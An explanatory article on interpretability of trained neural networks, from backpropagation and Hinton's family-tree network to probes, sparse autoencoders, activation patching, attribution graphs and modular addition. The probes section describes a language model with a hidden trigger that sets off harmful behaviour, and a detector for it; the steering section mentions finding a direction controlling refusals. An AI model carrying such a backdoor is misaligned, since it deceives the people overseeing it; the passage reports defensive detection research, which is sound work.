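# Interpretability and self-correction of learned mappings in backpropagation-trained neural networks

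## What is a learned mapping, and why was it thought closed to the network itself?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for any input. A training procedure, usually backpropagation, starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The learned mapping is the function from inputs to outputs that the trained network computes.

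In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that a network has no access to what it has learned in this way. They accepted that networks acquire real knowledge, but argued that a network can use that knowledge only to perform the task it has learned.

### One step of training

A simple network might have one input, one output and a single unit between them, called a hidden unit because it is neither the input nor the output. The hidden unit multiplies the input *x* by a weight *w₁*, and the output unit multiplies the result by a weight *w₂*. If *w₁* is 0.5 and *w₂* is 2, an input of 2 gives 1 at the hidden unit and 2 at the output. These two results are called activations, and they are temporary values recomputed for each input. A forward pass is one run from input to output, with the weights unchanged.

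Suppose the right answer was 3. Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the squared difference between the actual and the desired output, which here comes to ½ × (2 − 3)² = 0.5. Backpropagation then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It starts at the output and moves backwards:

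- The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 − 3 = −1.
- For *w₂*, multiply that by the hidden activation: −1 × 1 = −1.
- For the hidden activation, multiply the output's slope by *w₂*: −1 × 2 = −2.
- For *w₁*, multiply the hidden unit's slope by the input: −2 × 2 = −4.

A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the loss. The procedure multiplies each slope by a small constant, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight. This raises *w₁* from 0.5 to 0.7 and *w₂* from 2 to 2.05. A second forward pass gives 1.4 at the hidden unit and 2.87 at the output, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.008.

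The hidden unit had no target value of its own. Its share of the error came back through *w₂*, and this is how hidden units come to represent things that no one specified. Real networks differ from this one mainly in size and in passing each unit's total through a curve. Rumelhart and colleagues used one that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Without a curve of this kind, extra layers add nothing, so the toy network, despite having two weights, only multiplies its input by 1.435.

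The correction also needed the number 3, which came from outside. When training ends, the desired outputs and the backward pass go away and only the forward pass remains. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compared the weights that are left to the program in an ordinary computer. (Connectionism is the study of the mind by means of such networks.)

A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and each layer works on the results of the layers before it. Many layers contain attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The activations determine how much each earlier token counts.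 The residual stream is a list of numbers at each token's position that every layer reads and adds its own result to. To write a sentence, the model produces a token, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass.

### Three meanings of "fixed rule"

People often describe a trained network as a fixed rule. They may mean that its weights no longer change, that the same input always gives the same output probabilities, or that the network handles every input with one algorithm that a person could write down in a few lines.

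Whoever runs a network chooses whether to freeze its weights, and most networks in use have frozen weights. With frozen weights, the same input produces the same probabilities because a forward pass is only arithmetic, though rounding on parallel hardware can shift the results slightly. A chatbot can still answer the same question differently because the software usually draws each token at random according to those probabilities. The input is the whole preceding text, so adding even one worked example to a request changes it.

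A learned mapping can be a compact algorithm, as a small task from Rumelhart and colleagues shows. Their network received a row of six on-or-off inputs and had to detect whether the row was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, it had solved the problem with two hidden units. The weights into one of them were roughly 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Mirror positions have opposite weights, so the weighted inputs of a symmetrical row sum to zero. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row sums to zero. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical row turns on one of the two units, which shuts the output off. In effect, the network computes a weighted sum for each half of the row and checks whether the two are equal.

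Another network could do the same job with eight hidden units, each tuned to one of the eight symmetrical rows. It would give the same yes or no on all 64 inputs, and its weights could be just as frozen and its outputs just as repeatable. But it would contain eight memorised cases and no rule of symmetry. If one symmetrical row were left out of its memory, it would get that row wrong, whereas the balancing network would not.

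So the first two meanings can hold while the third fails, and a network's answers on familiar inputs will not show whether the third holds. Networks can also fall anywhere between the extremes by combining heuristics, which are partial rules that each help on some inputs. Smolensky expected something like this. In his account, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, so its behaviour can roughly resemble hard rules but will typically depart from them in places.

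### Hinton's family trees

The symmetry network received complete information about each of its 64 rows. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its makers, wanted to know whether a network could find structure that its inputs did not display. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), he drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The trees yield 104 facts of the form "Victoria has husband James". Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to name the second person.

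Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had its own input unit, so the input did not make Victoria any more similar to James than to Sophia. The person units fed into six hidden units, the relationship units fed into another six, and both groups fed into a central layer of twelve. After Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 sweeps, it got all 100 right, with the correct output units above 0.8 and all the others below 0.2.

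He then looked at the weights from the 24 people to their six hidden units. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these features appears in the training facts. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same place on the other tree produced similar activations, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

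None of the six units encoded the first person's sex, which at first surprised Hinton. His explanation was that the relationship words probably made it redundant, since an aunt is a woman regardless of whose aunt she is. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. Training had kept the distinctions that lowered the loss, whether or not a person would find them obvious.

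Four facts remained for testing. Hinton ran the procedure twice from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight trials are very few, but they do rule out the simplest explanation, that the network merely tallied which people and answers appeared together. The training data never paired the person in a test case with the right answer but did pair that person with other answers, so tallying would have favored the wrong ones.

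"Nationality" and "generation" are Hinton's words for what he saw in the weights. He noted that one can avoid asking whether the network understands "old" by listing the people for whom a unit is active. The network also ran in only one direction, so it could produce James from Victoria and "husband", but not "husband" from Victoria and James. Hinton would have preferred a network that could complete a fact from any two of its terms, but he settled for this one because the alternative would have been bigger and learned more slowly.

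### In the network, but not for it

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, used Hinton's network to explain Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's idea. The network is sensitive to nationality, since it responds differently to English and Italian people, but nothing in it registers that it has this feature. The feature is only a link in the causal chain from input to answer. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, quotes Clark and Karmiloff-Smith as calling this "knowledge in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system". Cleeremans and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge in the network from knowledge for the network.

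The reason is that a network stores many facts in the same weights. This is why learning about the English helped Hinton's network with the Italians. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith acknowledged this advantage, but pointed out that interweaving everything makes it practically impossible to work on one aspect of the knowledge separately from the rest. Hinton's network could not even sort its 24 people by nationality, although one of its units did almost exactly that on every forward pass. Sorting them would have required someone to attach a new output and train it.

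Karmiloff-Smith (1994), in *Précis of Beyond modularity*, used the term "representational redescription" for the process by which information already in a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that system. *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) quotes a passage from the 1993 paper which says that implicit knowledge is the end point of learning for a network but the starting point for a child. Although McClelland built some of the networks under discussion, he thought this criticism was correct for standard networks.

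One of Karmiloff-Smith's examples comes from French, where *un mouchoir* means both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". Young children use the phrase correctly. Later, some begin to say *un de mouchoir* when they mean one and not two. This is wrong, but it separates two functions that the correct form combines. Later still, they drop the extra word and sound just as they did before. According to Karmiloff-Smith, though, their speech now rests on a different kind of representation, one potentially open to conscious thought and planning.

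She also held that success, rather than failure, sets off the process, so the child reworks what already functions well. Backpropagation has no parallel to this because it changes weights only to reduce error. If the toy network had output exactly 3, every slope would have been zero and neither weight would have moved.

### Two replies

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted most of the diagnosis. He compared trained networks to a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. This behaviour makes excellent evolutionary sense, but the cuckoo doesn't understand the reason for it. However, Dennett warned against overstating how firmly such knowledge is fixed in place. For example, a trained pianist who has practised only with the hands will probably still play an organ's pedals better than a beginner.

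Dennett disagreed with Clark and Karmiloff-Smith about where redescription comes from. They thought that theories which start from public language have the order backwards, and that language is more plausibly a product of a deeper capacity to redescribe. Dennett suspected that language comes first. A small child hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and repeats it near the stove with hardly any idea of what it means. Understanding develops later, out of the habit of commenting. Early on, the words serve as labels, which are useful because they are easy to recognise again, like a check mark on a shoebox one has already searched. Once experiences have labels, the child can compare, store and rearrange the labels themselves. On this view, a dog has a concept of cat in the sense that it deals competently with cats, but it cannot consider the concept or wonder whether cats are animals.

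Dennett was speculating and had no experiment to support his proposal. It makes the dispute relevant to language models, which no one in 1993 had in mind, because they are trained on the labels that Dennett thought made redescription possible. If he was right, a network that has mastered language has at least the ingredients of redescription. On Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's view, a network could use language fluently while its knowledge remained as inaccessible to it as it was in Hinton's network.

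In *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* (1993), the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen questioned whether anything needs redescribing. She took up another of Karmiloff-Smith's tasks, in which children draw a man that does not exist. A child with a well-practised routine for drawing people may at first manage only to leave out a leg, while an older child may swap an arm and a leg. Karmiloff-Smith inferred that the older child had recoded the routine into separate, explicit parts. Abrahamsen pointed out that the child had concepts of legs and arms all along. She suggested that children may instead develop general processes that pick out the relevant concept, manipulate it, and use it to find where the old routine divides into parts. She thought it simpler to posit flexible ways of using old representations than to posit new ones, but conceded that the data did not decide between the two accounts.

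The only concrete mechanism on offer came from Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, who had suggested keeping the trained network as it was and pruning the least relevant units from a copy, to obtain a leaner version that would be easier to manipulate. Abrahamsen liked the idea but doubted that it would work. A simple network merges the steps of a procedure, and removing units does not guarantee that the steps can be recovered. A pruned copy would also need its missing units regrown before it could fully adapt to a new domain.

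Children also seem to reuse something smaller than a whole network. When asked to pick dolls for a grandmother and her family, many six-year-olds choose a child and a grey-haired woman, as if they had taken their idea of a mother and made her older. Abrahamsen observed that an ordinary trained network already does something like this. A new input produces activations similar to those of the old inputs it most resembles, which makes the old knowledge available without copying it. If she was right, the absence of a second, explicit set of representations would not by itself show that a network's knowledge is inaccessible to it, and one would have to look at what the network can do with that knowledge.

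### Four things to test

"Knowledge for the network" is too vague to measure, but it implies several abilities that researchers can test for separately. A network might have one of them and lack the others.

Adapting means using what training put into the weights for a purpose that training did not include, without changing the weights. Hinton's network passed seven of its eight trials on new facts, but those facts were new instances of the task it was trained on. It had no way to take on a new task, such as sorting people by nationality.

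Another is judging, which means telling the network's right answers from its wrong ones. Hinton found that the activations of the correct output units stood out less sharply from the rest on the held-out facts than on the training facts. A person could read this as a rough sign of uncertainty, but no part of the network used it. Cleeremans and colleagues later trained a second network to bet on whether the first was right.

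Correcting an answer requires knowing what to change, not just that the answer is wrong. Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, imagined someone who has just walked off a cliff and resolves never to do "that" again. The person's last act was to move the left leg forward, but giving up moving the left leg is clearly the wrong lesson. Backpropagation assigns blame precisely to each weight, but only when someone supplies the right answer. The test is whether a trained network can improve a wrong answer without being given the right one.

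The last ability is explaining, or reporting what led to an answer. Verbal report belongs to the highest of Karmiloff-Smith's levels, and it is the easiest of the four abilities to mistake for something else. Her French-speaking children sounded the same before and after redescription. Likewise, a language model trained on millions of human explanations can give a sensible account of an answer even if the account is unrelated to the activations that produced the answer. The report has to match what happened inside the network, and checking this requires a way to examine the network that does not rely on its own reports.

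## How do researchers read a trained network, and how far can a reading be trusted?

Researchers now routinely attach a new output, called a probe, to a trained network and train only the probe. Hinton's network would have needed one to sort its people by nationality. Probes are the simplest tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

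*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. To reach that understanding, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Hinton could use single hidden units as the parts, but this often fails in larger networks because one unit responds to several unrelated things.

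### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs, records the activations *h* at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. The network's own weights stay as they are. A linear probe computes

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* and *b* are the probe's own weights and *g* turns the total into a prediction, such as a probability. The result is an accuracy on inputs that the probe did not see in training.

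A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the second is 1 for French sentences and 0 for English ones. A probe with weights 0 and 1 identifies the language perfectly. But if the next layer multiplies the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, changing the second can't change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that real networks can hold unused information left over from earlier processing. In a language model, whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream can stay there after the last layer that needed it.

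A probe can also succeed by detecting something that accompanies the property, or by learning the task itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels as a check, and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from the probe's own learning.

Testing for use requires interference. If *w* is the direction that a yes-or-no probe reads, a researcher can delete it from the activations:

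*h′* = *h* − (*h·w* / *w·w*) *w*

If deleting information from the network makes it do worse at its task, that information mattered. If performance doesn't change, the network may still have used the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

For some purposes, it is enough that information is present in a network's activations. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a language model that behaved normally until a trigger in its input set off harmful behaviour. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its average activations after the answers "yes" and "no". This difference gave a direction, and activations on new inputs lay further along it when the trigger was present. The AUROC, the chance that a random triggered case scores above a random untriggered one, was over 0.99,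 where guessing gives 0.5. The direction is therefore a good detector, and finding it required no examples of the trigger. But MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the triggered and untriggered cases were so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the result does not show that this direction represents danger in the network.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A probe can test only for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for structure without choosing the concepts first. The method assumes that a layer's activations on any one input are a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much larger set. A layer could then represent far more features than it has units, which would explain why single units respond to unrelated things.

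The autoencoder is itself a small network. It takes in the activations *h*, computes a much longer list of feature activations *z*, and rebuilds *h* from them:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *c*),  *ĥ* = *Dz*

Here *E*, *c* and *D* are weights, and σ sets negative totals to zero. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z₁* + *z₂* + …). The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or another language model then names each feature after examining the inputs that activate it most strongly.

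This supports a broader claim than a probe does, because it concerns the whole activation. Researchers can replace *h* with *ĥ* and measure how much worse the network performs. A transcoder extends the idea from activations to a step of computation. Besides attention heads, most layers of a language model contain a feed-forward block, a set of ordinary hidden units that processes each token position separately. A transcoder learns to produce the block's output from its input, using sparse features in between.

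Neither tool can show that the features it finds are the network's own units. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features, although common and clear-cut ones tend to recur. Features can also miss cases they should cover. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. When researchers already know which concept they want, simple probes have detected it better than sparse autoencoders, which remain useful for finding features that nobody thought to look for.

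### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what a component does by copying activations from one run into another. It takes three forward passes:

- The clean run uses an input on which the network shows the behaviour. The researcher records a score *M*, such as how far the right answer ranks above a wrong one.
- The corrupted run uses a matched input that lacks the crucial information. The researcher saves its activations.
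- The patched run repeats the clean input, but one component gets its activation from the corrupted run. Everything after it runs as usual.

The component's effect is *M*(clean) − *M*(patched). A large drop means that the component carried information the behaviour depended on. Researchers also patch in the other direction, from clean to corrupted, to see whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour.

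Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a variant of this method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, tiny by 2026 standards. In the task they studied, indirect object identification, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

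The corrupted sentences had the same form but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Because no name is repeated, the sentence doesn't indicate which name should come next. Wang and colleagues then patched one head at a time using their variant, path patching, which sends the corrupted activation only along chosen routes. They began with the routes that lead to the output without passing through other heads.

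Three late heads caused large drops. On clean sentences they attended mostly to "Mary", drawing most of their information from that token. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens directly through each head's weights. The name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name movers.

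Further patching helped explain why the name movers attended to Mary and not to John. It identified four heads in the middle layers whose activations, when corrupted, caused the name movers to shift their attention back towards the first "John". These four heads in turn depended on earlier heads that were active at the second "John" and attended to the first one or to the word after it. Together, these steps form an algorithm: detect the name that occurs twice, turn the name movers away from it, and copy the name that remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit, the set of components that accounts for the behaviour, contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

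Patching reveals only what differs between the two inputs. Both kinds of sentence had the same grammar, so patching a component that only processed grammar would have had no effect. Wang and colleagues also did not explain the feed-forward blocks, although the model could not do the task when they disabled all those after the first layer.

### Steering

To steer a network, a researcher adds a direction to its activations, or removes one, and observes how its behaviour changes. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over prompts that have some property and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. In 2024, for example, Arditi and colleagues searched over layers and token positions for a direction that would make a model more or less likely to refuse requests.

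Patching uses an activation from one particular input, whereas a good steering direction works on many new inputs. This is strong evidence that the direction can control the behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the network produces that behaviour without intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about a related kind of intervention. Critics warned that it could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation still let them predict and manipulate the network. That is a good reply for someone who wants to control the network, but not for someone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer.

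### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces a single output back to the prompt through named features. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the feed-forward blocks. They run the original network on the prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. Then they compute how much each active feature contributed to each later one. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the formula in its simplest form:

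*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source feature and *w*(*s*→*t*) is its effective weight on the target. A feature with activation 3 and an effective weight of 0.4 adds 1.2 to the target's total. The researchers then prune the weak links, which leaves a diagram that runs from the input tokens to the output token.

Transcoders do not reproduce the blocks perfectly, so the graph also needs error nodes for whatever they miss. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, includes these nodes too. With the errors added back, the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match is built in, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Leaving the errors out is a harder test. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers tried this with an 18-layer language model, the replacement matched the original's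 top prediction on only about 50% of prompts.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended to "Mary", only that information moved from "Mary" to the end of the sentence. In the indirect-object circuit, it would omit the step in which four heads shift the name movers' attention away from "John". An attribution graph offers the most complete account of a single output, but its links are hypotheses about the original network until someone tests them by patching or steering.

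### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for judging their own explanation. To run the circuit *C* alone, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average activation on the three-name sentences. *F*(*C*) is the circuit's average logit difference, and *F*(*M*) is the whole model's.

- Faithfulness asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
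- Completeness asks whether the two still match after damage. For every set *K* of the circuit's parts, removing *K* from both should leave similar scores, so |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small.
- Minimality asks whether every part is needed. For each part there should be some set *K* such that, once *K* is gone, removing that part as well changes the score noticeably.

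The circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. But Wang and colleagues had already found a reason not to rely on this figure, since a circuit can be faithful while leaving out parts that the model can use. When they knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A smaller circuit without these backup heads was just as faithful as the full one.

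Completeness was the hardest test. The 26-head circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. All 26 heads met the minimality criterion, some by as little as 1% of that difference. The circuit can therefore do most of the task on its own, but it does not fully explain how the model does it.

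### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Wang and colleagues' three criteria compare only outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, wanted an explanation to match the network at every intermediate step. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of stages and define two translations, one from activations to the explanation's symbols and one back again. Four axioms must then hold on all but a small share of inputs:

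- Prefix equivalence: after the same number of stages from the start, the network's translated activations equal the explanation's symbols.
- Component equivalence: the same holds for each stage separately, when the explanation starts from the network's own translated state.
- Prefix replaceability: if the explanation carries out the early stages and the network finishes the job, the final output does not change.
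- Component replaceability: the output also survives when the explanation carries out just one stage.

The prefix versions are necessary because small errors in single stages can add up.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that they had trained to solve 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*x₀* or *x₁*" and "*x₁* or not *x₂*", and solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause. Their problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 possible assignments. The network answered 99.76% of the test problems correctly.

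In their reading, the first layer gathers the two terms of each clause in one place. In the second layer, 34 hidden units check the formula against various assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of the units is strongly active. They wrote two descriptions of these units. In the simple one, a unit turns on if the formula is true under any assignment on its list. The more detailed one uses decision trees to account for assignments that lower a unit's activation. The error rates below are upper confidence limits.

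| Test at the 34 units | Decision trees | Simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| Description gets the pattern of active units wrong | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Final answer changes when the description replaces the network up to this point | 1.28% | 0.29% |
| The same, without amplification | 24.9% | 13.5% |

The simple description was worse at predicting which units were active but better at preserving the final answer, so a test of the output alone would have favored the less accurate description of the network's internals. The last row shows another weakness. A unit counted as active above 0.5, but Palumbo and colleagues had to set active units to 2 when translating back into activations. Without this higher value the answers often changed, which suggests that the network depends on how strongly units are active, not just on whether they are.

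The verdict also depends on how strictly researchers compare the steps. Palumbo and colleagues checked a well-known account of a network that does modular addition. The account passed when they treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later stages, but it failed completely when they compared the values at one stage to one decimal place.

### When many explanations fit

A network can have many explanations that all score perfectly. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The units of each circuit could stand for logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, giving 45,543 readings in total. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from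 two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly under interventions, in 159 placements altogether.

Repeating the experiment with other network sizes and random starts never produced a network with just one circuit reading. Checking internal states alone does not solve this problem, because each of the 45,543 readings already fitted the activations in its circuit.

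Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Larger networks might allow fewer explanations because they do more with each unit. Networks trained on several logic gates at once gave this idea some support, since they had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. No one can run such an exhaustive search on a language model, so we don't know how many rival explanations a typical language-model circuit has.

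A more radical reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can likewise accept several explanations. This reply is less helpful for checking whether a network's own account of its reasoning is true, because the account could match one reading and contradict another.

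### Beyond the inputs tested

An explanation that fits the inputs used to find it may fail on others, so Wang and colleagues tested theirs on a new kind of input. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", to the middle of the passages, so that both names appeared twice before the model had to answer. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues had correctly predicted this failure from the circuit, although they conceded that people could have found these examples without it. The four middle heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account did not cover.

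Their score measures only the choice between two names. On that measure, GPT-2 small was right 99.3% of the time, but it gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task. A circuit that explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" may not explain why it sometimes gives another word a higher probability than either name.

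A task can also involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different variants of the same task can share few connections and perform poorly on each other's examples. It proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them and finding a circuit for each group. This should give more accurate explanations, but it also produces more of them, and a new input may not fit any group.

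### Large models in 2026

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4. Detailed graphs are harder to scale. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion weights, the transcoders alone took about 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Barez and colleagues. The Jacobian lens, which needs less computing, estimates which words an intermediate activation will tend to promote later in the output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it gave its clearest results between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

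Language models have also begun to do some of the interpreting. *ADAG* (2026) automates the description of attribution graphs and applies the method to models with 8 and 32 billion weights. Automation adds the risk that the interpreting model will recall an explanation instead of finding one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the indirect-object circuit by referring to the published work, which it wrongly credited to Anthropic.

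Researchers have few measurements of how much behaviour such explanations capture. The survey says a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, but gives no source for the figure. The best-documented numbers are the 87% for one narrow task in GPT-2 small and the 50% agreement for the fully replaced 18-layer model. These measure different things, and neither comes from a frontier model. Barez and colleagues add that reconstructions tend to be more accurate for factual recall and grammar than for arithmetic or complex reasoning. They advise checking the reconstruction on the particular model and task before drawing strong conclusions.

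Some researchers instead try to build networks that are easier to read. In one approach, training forces most of the weights to zero, which leaves much smaller circuits. The resulting network is less capable than an ordinary one of the same size, and training it takes far more computing power. Keeping such networks readable is still difficult beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has.

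## Does a trained network follow one rule or many partial ones?

People who hear the made-up verb "wug" readily form the past tense "wugged", as if they were applying a rule for adding *-ed*. In *On learning the past tenses of English verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) thought that people could do this without storing the rule anywhere, just as the mechanism that builds a honeycomb contains no statement of the honeycomb's regular pattern. They were opposing an extreme version of the rule-based view, in which the brain stores the rules of language as explicit statements accessible only to its language system. To make their case, they built a network that produced both "walked" and "went" from a single set of weights.

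### The past-tense debate

*Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes Rumelhart and McClelland's network in modern terms. The network represented each verb as a set of overlapping three-sound pieces, and one layer of weights mapped the features of the present-tense pieces to those of the past tense. It had no hidden units. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular, using a procedure older than backpropagation.

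Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network's mistakes showed it had no rule. They estimated that it ranked the correct past tense first for only about 67% of verbs. It produced blends such as "ated" and treated the regular verb "ping" as irregular, giving "pang", whereas children more often do the reverse and say "comed". Splitting words into three-sound pieces also lost information. In the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words contain the same set of pieces. Pinker and Prince instead proposed two mechanisms, a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones.

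Marcus (2003) defines a rule as a relation between variables. For example, "progressive form = stem + *ing*" holds for any stem, so it applies to "wug" as well as to "walk".

Many of Pinker and Prince's criticisms turned out to be specific to one early network. Kirov and Cotterell trained a modern one on most of a set of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and tested it on held-back verbs. It got 98.9% of the new regular verbs right but only 28.6% of the new irregular ones. All its errors on irregular verbs were forms like "throwed", which a person who had never heard "throw" would probably say too. It got "slung" right, presumably by analogy with "flung" and "clung". A program that learns explicit rules got every new regular verb right, but it never ranked an irregular form first, even for irregular verbs in its training data.

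This still doesn't show whether the modern network had a rule. Kirov and Cotterell set that question aside because they would count any system that picks up systematic patterns as rule-governed. They also couldn't say whether the network handled regular and irregular verbs by separate routes.

Psychologists had the same difficulty with people. McClelland and Patterson write in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that the rule account predicts that children acquire the regular past-tense ending suddenly and apply it uniformly, and that brain damage can impair it separately. The network account makes the opposite predictions. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear which account had won. A cleaner test needs a task with an exact rule and a network whose internals researchers can inspect.

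### Addition on a clock

Modular addition wraps round at some number *p*, as hours wrap round at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do it with *p* = 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. As in Hinton's family-tree network, each item had its own input unit.

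The trained network turns each number into angles. For a frequency *k*, which is a whole number, *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which give a position on a circle. It then combines the angles *x* and *y* of the two inputs:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

These steps require multiplication, which the attention heads and hidden units approximate. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

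*Q*(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The sum runs over a few frequencies. A cosine equals 1, its maximum, only when its angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or *p*, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, every cosine is below 1, because *p* is prime and *k* is smaller than *p*.

An ordinary clock shows the steps for 10 + 3 with *p* = 12 and *k* = 1. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their (cosine, sine) pairs are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock. Candidate 1 is at that angle, so it scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and candidate 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

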